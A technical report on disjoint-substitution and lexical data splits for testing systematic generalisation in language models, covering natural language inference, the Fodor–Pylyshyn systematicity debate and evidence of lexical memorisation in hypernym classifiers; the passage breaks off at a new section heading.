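# Disjoint-Substitution Train and Test Splits as a Test of Systematic Generalisation

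## Background: sentence inference, train and test sets, and systematicity

A disjoint-substitution split divides a dataset into examples for training a language model and examples for testing it. Each example is a pair of sentences that differ by one word, such as "The children are holding flowers" and "The children are holding plants", and the model must decide whether the first sentence implies the second. "Flowers" and "plants" are the substituted words of that pair. No substituted word in the training examples is also a substituted word in the test examples. Researchers use this split to test whether a model has learned a general relation between words or has only memorised which pairs of words go with which answer. The method combines the ordinary machine-learning practice of testing on unseen data with an argument about the human mind from the 1980s.

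### Training, validation and test sets

A machine-learning model uses a fixed procedure and a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters, to turn an input into an answer. Training changes the parameters a little at a time until the answers match the correct labels on a collection of examples, the training set. A model could get all of those examples right just by storing them, so its builders keep other examples back as a test set and count how many it gets right. If test examples also appear in the training set, the score will be too high.

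The test set can also leak more slowly, without any training on it. A researcher who checks the test score after every change and keeps the changes that raise it ends up fitting the design to the test set. The usual remedy is to use a third portion of the data, the validation (or development) set, for all intermediate checks and to keep the test set for the end.

*State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022), a review of work on natural language processing, recounts that for decades the only condition researchers commonly placed on how test data relate to training data was that the two be different. They met this condition by splitting the data at random. Both sets therefore come from the same distribution, and their examples are described as "independent and identically distributed" (i.i.d.), meaning that every example is drawn with the same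 odds and no draw affects the next.

A little notation makes the point exact. Write x for an input and y for its label. The probability of meeting the two together is

p(x, y) = p(x) · p(y | x),

which is how often the input turns up, times how likely the label is given that input. A random split keeps both factors the same in training and test. A disjoint-substitution split changes p(x) on purpose, because certain words now fill the substituted slot on one side only. It leaves p(y | x) alone: the rule that fixes the right answer is the same as before.

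Scores on random splits have climbed fast. On GLUE, a popular suite of language tests, they rose from between 60 and 70 at its release in 2018 to above 90 within a year. Hupkes and colleagues contrast this rise with many studies in which models with top scores on random splits failed when the test data were deliberately made to differ from the training data.

### Pretraining, fine-tuning and word vectors

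Most language models go through more than one round of training. In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of ordinary text without human labels, because the right answers come from the text itself. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) describes this process for BERT, a model of about 100 million parameters pretrained on some 3.3 billion words. The procedure picks 15% of the word pieces in a passage and usually replaces each with a blank, so that "lunch was delicious" becomes "lunch was ___", and BERT predicts the missing pieces. In fine-tuning, engineers add a small classifier on top of the pretrained model and train the model further on labelled examples of one task.

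A fine-tuned model has two training sets, the pretraining data and the much smaller set used later for fine-tuning. Splitting the task data into train and test sets controls only what the model sees in fine-tuning. A word that is absent from the fine-tuning data may still have appeared thousands of times in pretraining.

A model represents a word as a word vector, also called an embedding, which is a list of numbers that places the word as a point in a space of many dimensions. The numbers depend on which other words occur near it. In counts from Wikipedia that Jurafsky and Martin (2025) give in an earlier draft of *Speech and Language Processing*, "cherry" occurs near "pie" 442 times and near "computer" twice, while "digital" occurs near "pie" 5 times and near "computer" 1,670 times. "Strawberry" occurs near similar words to "cherry", so their vectors are close together. Older methods give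 each word one fixed vector, while BERT and its successors compute a new one for each occurrence, based on the sentence around it.

Word vectors let a classifier handle a word that wasn't in its training set, provided the set contained words with similar vectors. But similarity is symmetric, and "cat" and "dog" have similar vectors although neither word implies the other. Similarity alone therefore doesn't show whether vectors also encode that "dog" implies "animal" but not the reverse.

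### Sentence inference and the effect of "not"

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding whether one sentence, the premise, entails another, the hypothesis. Until 2015 the hand-labelled datasets for it were small. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, then presented the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, SNLI, with 550,152 training pairs, 10,000 development pairs and 10,000 test pairs. They showed about 2,500 online workers the captions of photographs, without the photographs, and asked for new captions of three sorts. For "Two dogs are running through a field", the instructions gave these examples:

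- entailment, a caption that is definitely true: "There are animals outdoors."
- neutral, a caption that might be true: "Some puppies are running to catch a stick."
- contradiction, a caption that is definitely false: "The pets are sitting on a couch."

The labels reflect what a sensible reader would infer rather than strict logic. For example, a sentence about dogs running in a field contradicts one about pets on a couch only if both describe the same scene. Bowman and colleagues collected five judgments each for about a tenth of the pairs. At least three judgments agreed for 98% of these pairs, but all five agreed for only 58%. As a precaution that anticipates the disjoint splits in this report, they also kept each original caption in only one of the three sets, though the words in the captions could recur in any set.

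Some inferences depend on a single word. "Dog" is a hyponym (a more specific word) of "animal", and "animal" is a hypernym (a more general word) of "dog". Because every dog is an animal, "dog" entails "animal", a relation between words that linguists call lexical entailment. In simple sentences, the same relation holds between the whole sentences, so "A dog is asleep" entails "An animal is asleep". The reverse is neutral, since the animal might be a cat.

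Negation reverses the direction of entailment. Geiger, Richardson and Potts (2020) use the example of "dance" and "move" in *Neural Natural Language Inference Models Partially Embed Theories of Lexical Entailment and Negation*. Whoever dances moves, so "dance" entails "move". But "not dance" does not entail "not move", because a person who isn't dancing may be walking. Instead, "not move" entails "not dance". The dancers are a subset of the movers, so everyone outside the set of movers is also outside the set of dancers. A context that reverses entailment like this is called downward monotone.

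| Change from premise to hypothesis | Without "not" | With "not" |
|---|---|---|
| "dance" to "move" (specific to general) | entailment | neutral |
| "move" to "dance" (general to specific) | neutral | entailment |

Every row and every column contains one of each label, so a model that ignores either the negation or the relation between the words will get half of a balanced collection wrong. The right answer depends on the two together, which is why Geiger and colleagues built the MoNLI dataset from pairs of this kind.

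A model could still fill in the table simply by storing a separate entry for each case, such as one for "dance, move, with not" and another for "plants, flowers, with not", with nothing connecting the entries.

### Systematicity

The central claim of a famous attack on neural networks is that a list of this sort is the wrong account of how people understand language. In the 1980s many psychologists took up connectionism, the programme of modelling the mind as a network of simple units joined by weighted connections. The older, "classical" view held that thinking consists of operations on structured symbols. Fodor and Pylyshyn's *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988) is the best-known defence of the classical view.

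Their argument starts from the observation that any English speaker who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". They use "systematicity" to mean that the ability to understand some sentences brings with it the ability to understand certain others. They contrast a real speaker with someone who has memorised an enormous phrase book. This person could learn any part of the book without the rest, and so might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, a gap that real speakers never have.

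Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by arguing that sentences have parts. Suppose a speaker knows that a noun phrase, a transitive verb and another noun phrase make a sentence, that "John" and "the girl" are noun phrases, and that "loves" is a transitive verb. Then the speaker can understand "John loves the girl", "the girl loves John", "John loves John" and "the girl loves the girl". If each sentence were an unstructured whole, knowing one would help with another no more than knowing the word "rabbit" helps with "tree". Fodor and Pylyshyn make the same argument about thought. Anyone who can think that John loves the girl can think that the girl loves John, so the two thoughts must be built from the same mental parts.

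They extend the point to inference, which brings it very close to NLI. Anyone who infers that John went to the store from "John and Mary went to the store", and from a version naming four people, will also infer it from a version naming three. A person who can make one inference of a given logical form can make others of the same form. By the same reasoning, a person who sees that not moving implies not dancing should see that not holding plants implies not holding flowers.

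That last step works only if the person knows what flowers are. Fodor and Pylyshyn restrict systematicity to grammar and exempt vocabulary. They think the phrase book is a fair model of how people learn words, since someone can learn "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". This exemption matters for any test that uses new words. However well a model has learned a rule about negation, it can't work out from that rule that a flower is a plant, so it has to get that knowledge from somewhere else.

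In a connectionist network as they describe it, having a unit for one thought does not require having a unit for its mirror image, so the architecture permits "punctate" minds, made up of unrelated abilities. Since there are no such minds, they concluded that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of thought, and that a network might at most be the machinery on which a classical, symbol-using system runs.

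Fodor and Pylyshyn did not claim that a network could never behave systematically, though later writers often read them that way. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, give the example of a language with only four sentences: aRa, aRb, bRa and bRb. A lookup table with four entries handles them all perfectly, but nothing about the table explains why it should have four entries rather than three. Vegner, de Souza and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioural vs. Representational Systematicity in End-to-End Models*, describe this as a distinction between systematic behaviour and systematic representations. They complain that most modern benchmarks measure the behaviour, while their makers claim to answer a challenge about the representations.

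The argument has well-known weak points. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on connectionism reports David Chalmers's reply that it proves too much, because the brain is a neural network, so if networks could not be systematic, people could not be either. Kenneth Aizawa and others objected that symbols don't guarantee systematicity. A programmer can write a symbolic system that accepts "John loves Mary" and rejects "Mary loves John". Goodale and Mascarenhas grant that such a system is possible but answer that it needs an extra, unmotivated rule about which names may go where, whereas the systematic version comes by default. Their reply has some force as a point about which theory is simpler, but it doesn't help determine whether a trained network has learned a systematic solution. Researchers have to check each network individually, because a network can be good at language with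 or without such a solution.

Opinion on today's models is still split. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) finds the evidence for compositional ability more positive in large language models than in earlier networks, though challenges remain. Goodale and Mascarenhas re-examined a much smaller network that Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni had trained specifically to combine invented words by rule. It struggled with rules even slightly different from those in its training and was inconsistent on many problems like those it was trained on. Both findings can be right because they concern different systems.

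### Compositionality and productivity

Systematicity is easily confused with compositionality and compositional generalisation. Compositionality is the principle that the meaning of an expression depends on the meanings of its parts and how they combine. It is a claim about meanings, while systematicity is a claim about abilities. Fodor and Pylyshyn hold that systematicity depends on compositionality, and they link the two by requiring that a word make roughly the same contribution wherever it occurs. Idioms don't meet this requirement, so knowing "kicked" and "bucket" is little help in understanding "the man kicked the bucket". If Aizawa is right, compositionality does not guarantee systematicity. *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives his conclusion in its strong form, that a compositional system need not contain any systematic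 relations. The usual term in machine learning is compositional generalisation, which means handling new combinations of parts correctly after meeting each part in training.

Productivity is the capacity to handle an unlimited range of expressions, including longer and more deeply nested ones than any met before, such as "this is the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat". Machine-learning researchers now tend to call it length generalisation. Fodor and Pylyshyn left it out of their main argument because a connectionist could simply deny that human abilities are unlimited, whereas nobody could plausibly deny that speakers who understand "John loves the girl" also understand "the girl loves John". A model may also be systematic without being productive, coping with every exchange of words in a six-word sentence but failing at sixty words. Robert Hadley later divided systematicity into degrees,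 according to how far a test sentence departs from the training sentences.

A disjoint-substitution split keeps length and nesting the same in the train and test sets and changes only the words. Suppose that a model, after training on such data, correctly answers that "The children are not holding plants" entails "The children are not holding flowers". It may have stored that pair of words with its label, or it may have combined the fact that flowers are plants with the rule that "not" reverses the direction of entailment. Either way, it gives the same answer and gets the same score. The rest of this report is about what a model has learned when it answers new examples correctly, and how much of that a careful choice of training and test examples can reveal.

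## What a random split rules out and what it leaves open

Larson and Shah (2026), in *Splytters*, a paper on a data-splitting software library, call random splitting the default practice and warn that it tends to put similar examples in both the training and test sets. Geiger and colleagues accept that a plain lookup table will fail if the test examples are kept out of training, but they argue that a random split of this kind "only diagnoses the most basic level of systematicity". A model can pass it by storing only a list of word pairs and their labels, as long as every pair appears somewhere in training.

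### Four learners and 24 examples

A small invented dataset for checking the argument uses four pairs of words: animals and dogs, animals and cats, mammals and horses, and vehicles and cars. Each pair appears in both directions in three negated sentences, "The woman is not painting ___", "The man is not photographing ___" and "The children are not drawing ___". "Not painting animals" entails "not painting dogs", but the reverse is neutral. This gives 8 ordered word pairs in 3 sentences each, or 24 examples, with 12 labelled entailment and 12 labelled neutral.

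Four imaginary learners train on some of these examples and answer the rest:

- The example table stores every complete training example with its label, and guesses when it meets anything else.
- The pair table stores a label for each ordered pair of words, together with a mark for whether "not" is present. It ignores the rest of the sentence.
- The word scorer keeps one score per word for how general the word is. It answers by comparing the two scores and never checks whether the words have anything to do with each other.
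- The relation learner works out whether one word names a kind of the other, and reverses the answer when "not" is present.

Researchers on word meaning worry a good deal about the word scorer. *HyperLex* (2016), which presents a collection of word pairs rated for lexical entailment, describes a simple version in which a learner that has seen "dog", "cow" and "cat" each paired with "animal" may give a high rating to any new pair ending in "animal", whatever the other word is.

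### How often a random split repeats a word pair

A random split puts 18 of the 24 examples in the training set and 6 in the test set. The example table scores 50% on average, since it has no entry for any test example and the labels are balanced. The random split therefore rules out the example table as an explanation for a high average score.

The pair table does far better. Suppose one of the test examples goes from "not painting animals" to "not painting dogs". The same ordered pair occurs in two other examples, one about photographing and one about drawing, and the pair table is stuck only if both of these also landed in the test set. Of the 23 other examples, 5 are in the test set. The chance that the first of the two is among them is 5/23, and the chance that the second is there as well is then 4/22:

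(5/23) × (4/22) = 20/506 ≈ 4%

The pair table therefore contains the answer about 96% of the time, and a random guess is right on half of the rest, so its expected score is 98%. In about 92% of such splits, every pair appears in the training set and the pair table scores 100%.

For a larger dataset, let t be the share of examples that go into training and m the number of examples per word pair. Each of the other m − 1 examples has a chance of 1 − t of missing the training set, so the chance that at least one of them gets in is approximately

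1 − (1 − t)^(m − 1).

For the toy case this gives 94%, slightly below the exact figure, because the test example has already taken one of only six places. In a big dataset the difference is negligible. With 80% of the data in training, the formula gives 80% for pairs that occur twice, 96% for pairs that occur three times and 99.8% for pairs that occur five times. If every pair occurs only once, it gives zero, and a random split keeps the training and test pairs separate automatically. The overlap comes from repetition, so how much a random split proves depends on how the dataset was built. MoNLI, for example, substitutes the same few nouns repeatedly.

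The formula also works for single words, with m as the number of examples that contain the word. In the negated part of MoNLI, Geiger and colleagues count 88 examples for "dog" and 4 for "mammal". If they had split these data at random, with 80% for training, a word in a test example would have had a 99% chance of also appearing in training if it was "mammal", and a practically 100% chance if it was "dog".

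### Keeping pairs, words and domains apart

The remedy is to choose the six test examples by their words. There are several ways to do so, and they stop different learners.

A pair-disjoint split might hold out the pair "animals" and "dogs". It has to hold out both orders, because a slightly more complex table could store the opposite label for each reversed pair. The pair table's accuracy then drops to 50%. The word scorer still gets all six right because it needs only one familiar word, and "animals" already has a high score from the examples with "cats".

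A word-disjoint split, which for sentence data is the disjoint-substitution split, could hold out "mammals" and "horses", since neither word occurs in any other pair. A word scorer that identifies words by spelling has no scores for them and must guess. A scorer that uses word vectors may be able to carry scores over from the training words, because the vector for "mammals" is probably close to the one for "animals", and "horses" close to "dogs" and "cats". The split that Geiger and colleagues used allows this, since "horse", "fish" and "creature" are on the training side and "dog", "mammal" and "animal" are on the test side.

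A domain-disjoint split largely prevents this by holding out a whole topic, here vehicles and cars. *Integrating Multiplicative Features into Supervised Distributional Methods for Lexical Entailment* (2018) uses such a split for bare word pairs, testing on one topic at a time. The paper's reason is that classifiers can benefit from memorising words under a random split, and from memorising regions of the vector space when only the words are kept apart.

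| Learner | Example-disjoint (random) | Pair-disjoint | Word-disjoint | Domain-disjoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example table | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pair table | about 98% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Word scorer | passes | passes | 50% by spelling; may pass by vectors | 50%, unless vectors mark generality in every topic |
| Relation learner | passes | passes | passes if it knows the words | passes if it knows the words |

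The conditions in the last two rows matter because Fodor and Pylyshyn made an exemption for vocabulary, so a model with exactly the right rule can still fail a word-disjoint test if it doesn't know that cars are vehicles.

The word scorer passes every split in the table if word vectors mark general words in some way that holds across topics. Detecting it would take examples that pair unrelated words. "Vehicles" is more general than "dogs", so the word scorer would wrongly predict that not painting vehicles entails not painting dogs. MoNLI has no such examples, because every substitution puts in a hypernym or a hyponym of the original word, so splitting the existing examples differently would not help.

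The closest parallel measured on real data comes from biology, where programs predict from the sequences of two proteins whether the proteins interact. Published accuracies were typically between 95% and 99%, nearly always on random splits. In *Cracking the black box of deep sequence-based protein–protein interaction prediction*, Bernett, Blumenthal and List (2024) suspected that the programs either used a tally for each protein, like the word scorer, or copied the answer from similar pairs. In two of the human datasets, most proteins occurred only in interacting pairs or only in non-interacting ones. As in the toy case, Bernett and colleagues calculated the expected accuracy of a program that is always right where such a tally would settle the answer and right half the time elsewhere. The results were 93.25% and 95.5%, close to what most of the real programs scored.

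They also shuffled the interacting pairs in the training data. Each protein kept roughly the same number of partners, but the pairings no longer made biological sense. Some programs still scored up to 97%. When they then trained on one group of proteins and tested on another with dissimilar sequences, every program performed at or near chance.

This shows how completely a random split can hide a word scorer, or its protein equivalent. It doesn't predict how a language model would perform on a domain-disjoint split, because pretraining provides a lot of information about the test words, while these programs had little information beyond the training pairs.

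Stricter splits also discard data. In *Data splitting to avoid information leakage with DataSAIL*, Joeres, Blumenthal and Kalinina (2025) drop any pair with one member on the training side and the other on the test side, and the same was done with the word pairs in HyperLex. They distinguish splits that share no items from splits that also keep similar items apart, which is roughly the difference between word-disjoint and domain-disjoint splits. They prove that finding the best split of the second kind is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case both exactly and fast. Their software first groups similar items and then divides the groups.

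A split should be judged by what it tests, not just by how far it lowers scores. *We Need to Talk About Random Splits* (2020) reports that random splits consistently overestimate performance, and Larson and Shah found splits that cut accuracy by as much as 36.1 points. But with one of their splits, on a dataset of film reviews, a classifier could tell the training and test sentences apart almost perfectly, yet accuracy did not change. The two sets differed in average sentence length (7.2 words against 15.3), and the model handled short and long sentences about equally well. That split would help to test whether a model copes with a change in length, but not whether it relies on memorised words. *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology* (2026), a review, likewise concludes that the choice of split should depend on the purpose of the test.

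### Older scales of novelty

Researchers were grading the novelty of test sentences long before these datasets existed. Hadley (1992), in *Compositionality and Systematicity in Connectionist Language Learning*, examined networks whose makers offered them as answers to Fodor and Pylyshyn, and separated three degrees of systematicity:

- Weak: the network handles new sentences after a training set in which every word has already occurred in every position it will occupy at test. Only the combinations are new.
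- Quasi: the network also handles new sentences with another sentence inside them, such as "Bob knows that Mary saw Tom", but only if "Tom" has already been the object of a simple sentence.
- Strong: the network handles words in positions where they never occurred in training. Phillips (1994), in *Connectionism and Systematicity*, gives the example of a model that has met "Mary" only as a subject and copes with "Mary" as an object.

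Hadley argued that people are strongly systematic from an early age. A child at the zoo who hears "this is an otter" may soon say that this otter is chasing the other one, without having heard "otter" as the subject of a sentence.

Hadley then used counting to show that one random split had tested only weak systematicity. St. John and McClelland had built a network that turned sentences into descriptions of who did what to whom. The 10 nouns, 10 verbs, and active and passive forms gave 2,000 possible sentences. The network trained on 1,750 of them and got 97% of the other 250 right. Hadley pointed out that any given noun fills any given position in 200 of the 2,000 sentences. The training set could lack that noun in that position only if all 200 were among the 250 test sentences, which would almost never happen by chance.

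The same thing happens in modern benchmarks. Vegner and colleagues suspect that the random split of SCAN, a set of artificial commands such as "walk thrice", tests only the weak level. Even with 98% of the training data removed, each test command without an "and" still occurred in training an average of 8 times.

Niklasson and van Gelder (1994), in *Can Connectionist Models Exhibit Non-Classical Structure Sensitivity?*, proposed a longer scale. At level 0, the test sentences are already in the training set. Level 1 has new sentences with every part in a familiar position, level 2 has a familiar part in a new position, and level 3 has a part that never appeared in training. Level 4 changes the depth of nesting, and level 5 combines a new part with a new depth. The two researchers admit that Hadley's strong systematicity matches none of these levels exactly, though they expected level 3 to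 be harder.

| Split | Hadley | Niklasson and van Gelder |
|---|---|---|
| Example-disjoint (random) | weak, if words recur often | level 1, if words recur often |
| Pair-disjoint | weak, if both words recur in other pairs | level 1, if both words recur in other pairs |
| Word-disjoint | no exact place; closest to strong | level 3, if only the task's own training data count |
| Domain-disjoint | same as word-disjoint | same as word-disjoint |

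The two scales fit these splits poorly. Both put the first two splits on the same step because they record which positions a word has occupied but not which words it has occurred with. That missing information accounts for the difference between the pair table's 98% and its 50%. Both scales also put the last two splits on the same step, because neither measures how similar a new word is to the old ones.

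The third problem is with the word-disjoint split itself. In MoNLI, "dog" appears where a noun belongs, so its grammatical position is ordinary. Its appearance in the scope of "not" is new, but Hadley's definitions cover only grammatical position. "Dog" is not really a new part either, since the word appeared many times in the model's earlier training. The upper steps, quasi-systematicity and levels 4 and 5, don't apply because none of the four splits changes the depth of nesting.

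Niklasson and van Gelder did run a clean level 3 test. Their network rewrote logical formulas, turning "if p then q" into "not p, or q" and back again. Four symbols gave 288 inferences. The network trained on the 126 without the symbol s and performed all 162 with s correctly, in five runs from different starting weights.

The success depended on a separate network, which had first given s a vector that marked it as a proposition, like p, q and r. Niklasson and van Gelder compare testing the network without this marking to expecting a person to use the word "zork" properly without knowing whether it is a noun or a verb. Pretrained word vectors likewise mark a word's category for a language model, and they can also carry information about its meaning.

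### Why two labels make the test weaker

Some tasks rule out memorised answers. In *Relations between Variables*, a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind* (2001), Marcus concentrates on rules that give every new input a new output. The simplest is copying, f(x) = x, and another is forming "walking" from "walk". Someone who correctly copies a new string cannot have memorised the answer, because that answer has never occurred before.

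Marcus gives four training items, 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each with itself as the right output, and asks for the output for 1111. People say 1111. A standard network that he trained on strings ending in 0 generally gave 1110. The training procedure had worked correctly, but the last digit had always been 0, so the network learned to output 0 there. The connections from an input unit that is always off also never change, because each change is proportional to the unit's activity. What the network learned about the other three digits didn't transfer to the fourth. Phillips had made a related argument about Hadley's strong level, that if a network has separate connections for "John" as subject and "John" as object, training one doesn't train the other.

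This is why word vectors matter so much for a word-disjoint split. If each word had its own input unit, as in many older networks, the units for the test words would never have been on during training, so the network would have learned nothing about those words. With vectors, old and new words use the same units. Marcus uses the term "training space" for the region of inputs that the training examples cover, and a new word can lie well inside it if its vector is similar to those of the training words.

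Marcus and his colleagues also ran what amounts to a word-disjoint test on seven-month-old infants. The infants listened for two minutes to strings with one pattern, such as "ga na ga" and "li ti li", then heard strings made entirely of new syllables. They paid attention longer when the new strings broke the pattern.

Sentence inference lacks the protection that copying has, because MoNLI has only two labels and a model has seen both many times before it meets the first test example. Marcus leaves open the case of functions like this, such as one that gives 1 for odd numbers and 0 for even ones, because it is harder to be certain what mechanism produced the answer. A longer test helps rule out guessing. Random guesses get all six toy examples right once in 64 attempts, and the chance of getting a couple of hundred right is negligible. But a longer test doesn't help rule out the word scorer,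 which isn't guessing. For a task with two labels, almost all of the evidence therefore has to come from the choice of test examples.

### Correlations that carry over to the test set

Models can pick up more than word pairs from a dataset. Linzen (2020), in *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, argues generally against test sets that come from the same distribution as the training set. He criticises a routine he calls Pretraining-Agnostic Identically Distributed (PAID) evaluation, in which researchers pretrain a model on any amount of text, fine-tune it on one part of a dataset and test it on another. Under a random split, any correlation in the training data also holds approximately in the test data, so a model that relies on the correlation is rewarded for it in both training and testing.

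Linzen's main example involves the word "not". Workers writing contradictions for a dataset like SNLI often just negate the given sentence, and they seldom use "not" when writing entailments. Models trained on such data therefore tend to answer "contradiction" whenever the second sentence contains a negation. This strategy works well on a random test set but fails on "the man is awake" and "the man is not sleeping", where the first sentence entails the second.

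He also describes a BERT model with high accuracy on the test set of MultiNLI, another large collection of sentence pairs. The model was still likely to answer that a sentence in which a detective follows a suspect entails one in which the suspect follows the detective. How much BERT relies on word order in this task varies widely with the starting weights of the added classifier and the order of the fine-tuning examples, so the training data do little to determine it.

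Linzen wants experts to build controlled test sets that nobody fine-tunes on, because a model fine-tuned on a benchmark can learn its accidental regularities. A disjoint-substitution split only partly meets this standard. It removes correlations between labels and particular substituted words, but its training and test examples still come from the same authors and the same procedure, and any pattern that doesn't depend on those words appears in both sets. Geiger and colleagues found signs of such a pattern in their own data. A BERT model with no pretraining, and so no knowledge of the test words, scored 62% where guessing gives 50%.

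## Splits with no shared words in word-pair classification

The disjoint-substitution split has a forerunner in research on hypernym detection, where a program is given only two words, x and y, and must decide whether y is a hypernym of x, as "animal" is of "cat". WordNet, a hand-built database of English words and their relations, lists many such pairs but has gaps, and researchers wanted programs that could find the missing pairs using ordinary text. By 2014 the best reported results came from classifiers that took the word vectors of x and y as input and were trained on labelled pairs.

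Levy, Remus and colleagues (2015), in *Do Supervised Distributional Methods Really Learn Lexical Inference Relations?*, argued that these classifiers had not learned a relation between two words. They built word vectors from 1.5 billion words of Wikipedia and gave the classifiers each word pair in four forms: the two vectors joined end to end, the difference between them, the vector of x alone, and the vector of y alone. The one-word forms were controls, because nobody can tell whether "animal" is a hypernym of a word they haven't seen.

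The experiments used five datasets, each with between 1,692 and 14,547 pairs. In two, BLESS and Baroni 2012, the positive examples were hypernym pairs. The other three covered looser implications, such as from "coat" to "warmth".

Levy and colleagues first trained a classifier on a random split using only the identity of y, without x or any word vectors. The classifier could recognise "animal" as a word from its training data but had no information about the word's meaning. On BLESS, the largest dataset, it reached an F1 of 0.960. (F1 is the harmonic mean of precision, the share of accepted pairs that are correct, and recall, the share of correct pairs that are accepted.) Adding word vectors did not change this score, but it raised F1 by 7 to 16 points on the other four datasets.

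A score that high is possible only if a given y nearly always has the same label in BLESS. The classifier had learned to predict the label from a particular word in a particular slot, which Levy and colleagues call lexical memorisation.

### Dividing the vocabulary

Their remedy was to split the words first and the pairs afterwards:

1. List every word that occurs in any pair.
2. Assign each word at random to the training side or the test side.
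3. Put a pair in the training set if both its words are on the training side, and in the test set if both are on the test side.
4. Discard every pair with one word on each side.

This is a lexical split, and its drawback is the fourth step. Suppose each word goes to the training side with probability p, independently of the words it pairs with. A pair then lands wholly on the training side with probability p² and wholly on the test side with probability (1 − p)², so the expected share of pairs that survive is

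p² + (1 − p)² = 1 − 2p(1 − p).

Dividing the vocabulary evenly keeps 50% of the pairs, which is the worst case. Putting 70% of the words on the training side keeps 58% of the pairs, and putting 90% there keeps 82%. But these uneven divisions leave very little to test on, only 9% of the original pairs in the first case and 1% in the second. Levy and colleagues lost about half of each dataset.

Giving the validation set its own vocabulary discards more pairs, because the surviving share is then a² + b² + c² for vocabulary shares a, b and c. Shwartz, Goldberg and Dagan (2016), in *Improving Hypernymy Detection with an Integrated Path-based and Distributional Method*, split 70,679 pairs three ways and kept 28,295, or 40%. The formula gives about 42% for the relative sizes of their final sets. The three-way lexical split of *HyperLex* kept 1,487 of 2,616 pairs, or 57%, where the formula again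 gives about 42%. A split can keep more pairs than the formula predicts by putting words that often occur together in the same set. A random split can also do so by luck, especially if a few words such as "animal" occur in a large share of the pairs.

Repeating the split also recovers some of the loss. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) divide their vocabulary into four groups, test on each group in turn, and repeat the process ten times. The two words in a pair have a one in four chance of falling in the same group, so if the groups are redrawn each time, about 94% of pairs are tested at least once.

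### Bananas and animals

The best F1 for BLESS fell from 0.960 to 0.665 on the lexical split. The table gives the scores Levy and colleagues report for all five datasets. Its last column shows the scores of a method with almost no training, which accepts a pair if the two vectors are similar enough.

| Dataset | Random split: identity of y | Random split: vectors added | Lexical split: best classifier | Lexical split: vector of y only | Lexical split: similarity only |
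|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kotlerman 2010 | 0.346 | 0.437 | 0.408 | 0.375 | 0.461 |
| BLESS | 0.960 | 0.960 | 0.665 | 0.637 | 0.197 |
| Baroni 2012 | 0.638 | 0.802 | 0.774 | 0.663 | 0.788 |
| Turney 2014 | 0.644 | 0.747 | 0.696 | 0.649 | 0.642 |
| Levy 2014 | 0.302 | 0.370 | 0.324 | 0.324 | 0.231 |

In four of the five datasets, the best classifier beat the one that saw only y by less than 5 points. So even with no words shared between training and test, the classifiers got nearly all of their performance from one word of the pair. In two datasets they also scored below plain similarity, which can't distinguish a hypernym from a hyponym.

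Levy and colleagues argue that a classifier given the vector of an unfamiliar y learns whether y looks like a category word, a "prototypical hypernym". They found that many of the features of y with the most weight come from phrases like "animals such as cats" and "cats and other animals". The vector for "animals" reflects how often "such" comes right after the word, and the vector for "cats" reflects how often "such as" comes right before it. Neither vector records that the two words appeared in the same phrase.

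To test this idea, they recombined the correct pairs from the test set. If (dog, animal) and (banana, fruit) are correct, the recombined pairs are (dog, fruit) and (banana, animal), which are almost certainly wrong. A classifier that has learned the relation should accept the first two pairs and reject the recombined ones, while one that only detects category words should accept all four.

Levy and colleagues call the share of recombined pairs that a classifier accepts its match error. Across all their classifiers and datasets, the results lay close to the line

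match error = 0.935 × recall.

A classifier that accepted 80% of the correct pairs would thus accept about 75% of the mismatched ones. This is very strong evidence that these classifiers had not learned the relation, and the F1 scores alone would not have provided it. That a classifier can do so well on BLESS while ignoring x suggests that the dataset has few negative examples like (banana, animal).

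### The missing term

The reason lies in the mathematics of the classifiers. Many of them were support vector machines, which judge a new pair (x, y) by comparing it with stored training pairs (xₛ, yₛ). A function called the kernel measures how alike two pairs are. With the two vectors joined end to end, the linear kernel is

K = x·xₛ + y·yₛ,

where the dot stands for the sum of the products of matching coordinates. For vectors of length 1, as here, that sum is their cosine similarity. The formula compares the new x with the old x and the new y with the old y. It has no term x·y, so the new x and the new y never meet. Taking the difference of the vectors adds two more terms,

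K = x·xₛ + y·yₛ − x·yₛ − y·xₛ,

but x·y is still missing.

There's a simpler way to see the consequence. Any linear classifier on the joined vectors, or on their difference, gives a pair a score of the form f(x) + g(y), plus a constant, and accepts the pair if the score is above zero. It follows that

score(dog, animal) + score(banana, fruit) = score(dog, fruit) + score(banana, animal),

because both sides add up the same four contributions. If the classifier accepts both correct pairs, the left side is positive. The right side must then be positive too, so the classifier accepts at least one of the mismatched pairs. More training data can't change this, and neither can a better split. This kind of classifier is a word scorer by construction.

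Levy and colleagues go too far in saying that polynomial kernels have the same flaw. Squaring the kernel for the joined vectors adds products of a coordinate of x with a coordinate of y, and a suitable weighted sum of these products gives x·y. The quadratic classifiers in their experiments could therefore have used the similarity of the two words. The mismatch results include those classifiers, so being able to represent a relation evidently wasn't enough for them to learn it.

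Levy and colleagues then designed a kernel that included x·y. Together with another kernel containing that term, it lowered the slope of the line from 0.935 to 0.618, so a classifier with 80% recall would still accept about half of the mismatched pairs. F1 on the lexical split rose from 0.769 to 0.859 on Baroni 2012 but fell from 0.696 to 0.641 on Turney 2014. They suspected that vectors built from each word's separate contexts might not contain the necessary information.

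The lexical split stopped the classifiers from recognising individual words, as intended, but they recognised a type of word instead. Removing shared words therefore takes away one shortcut without forcing a model to learn a relation.

### Changing the examples as well as the split

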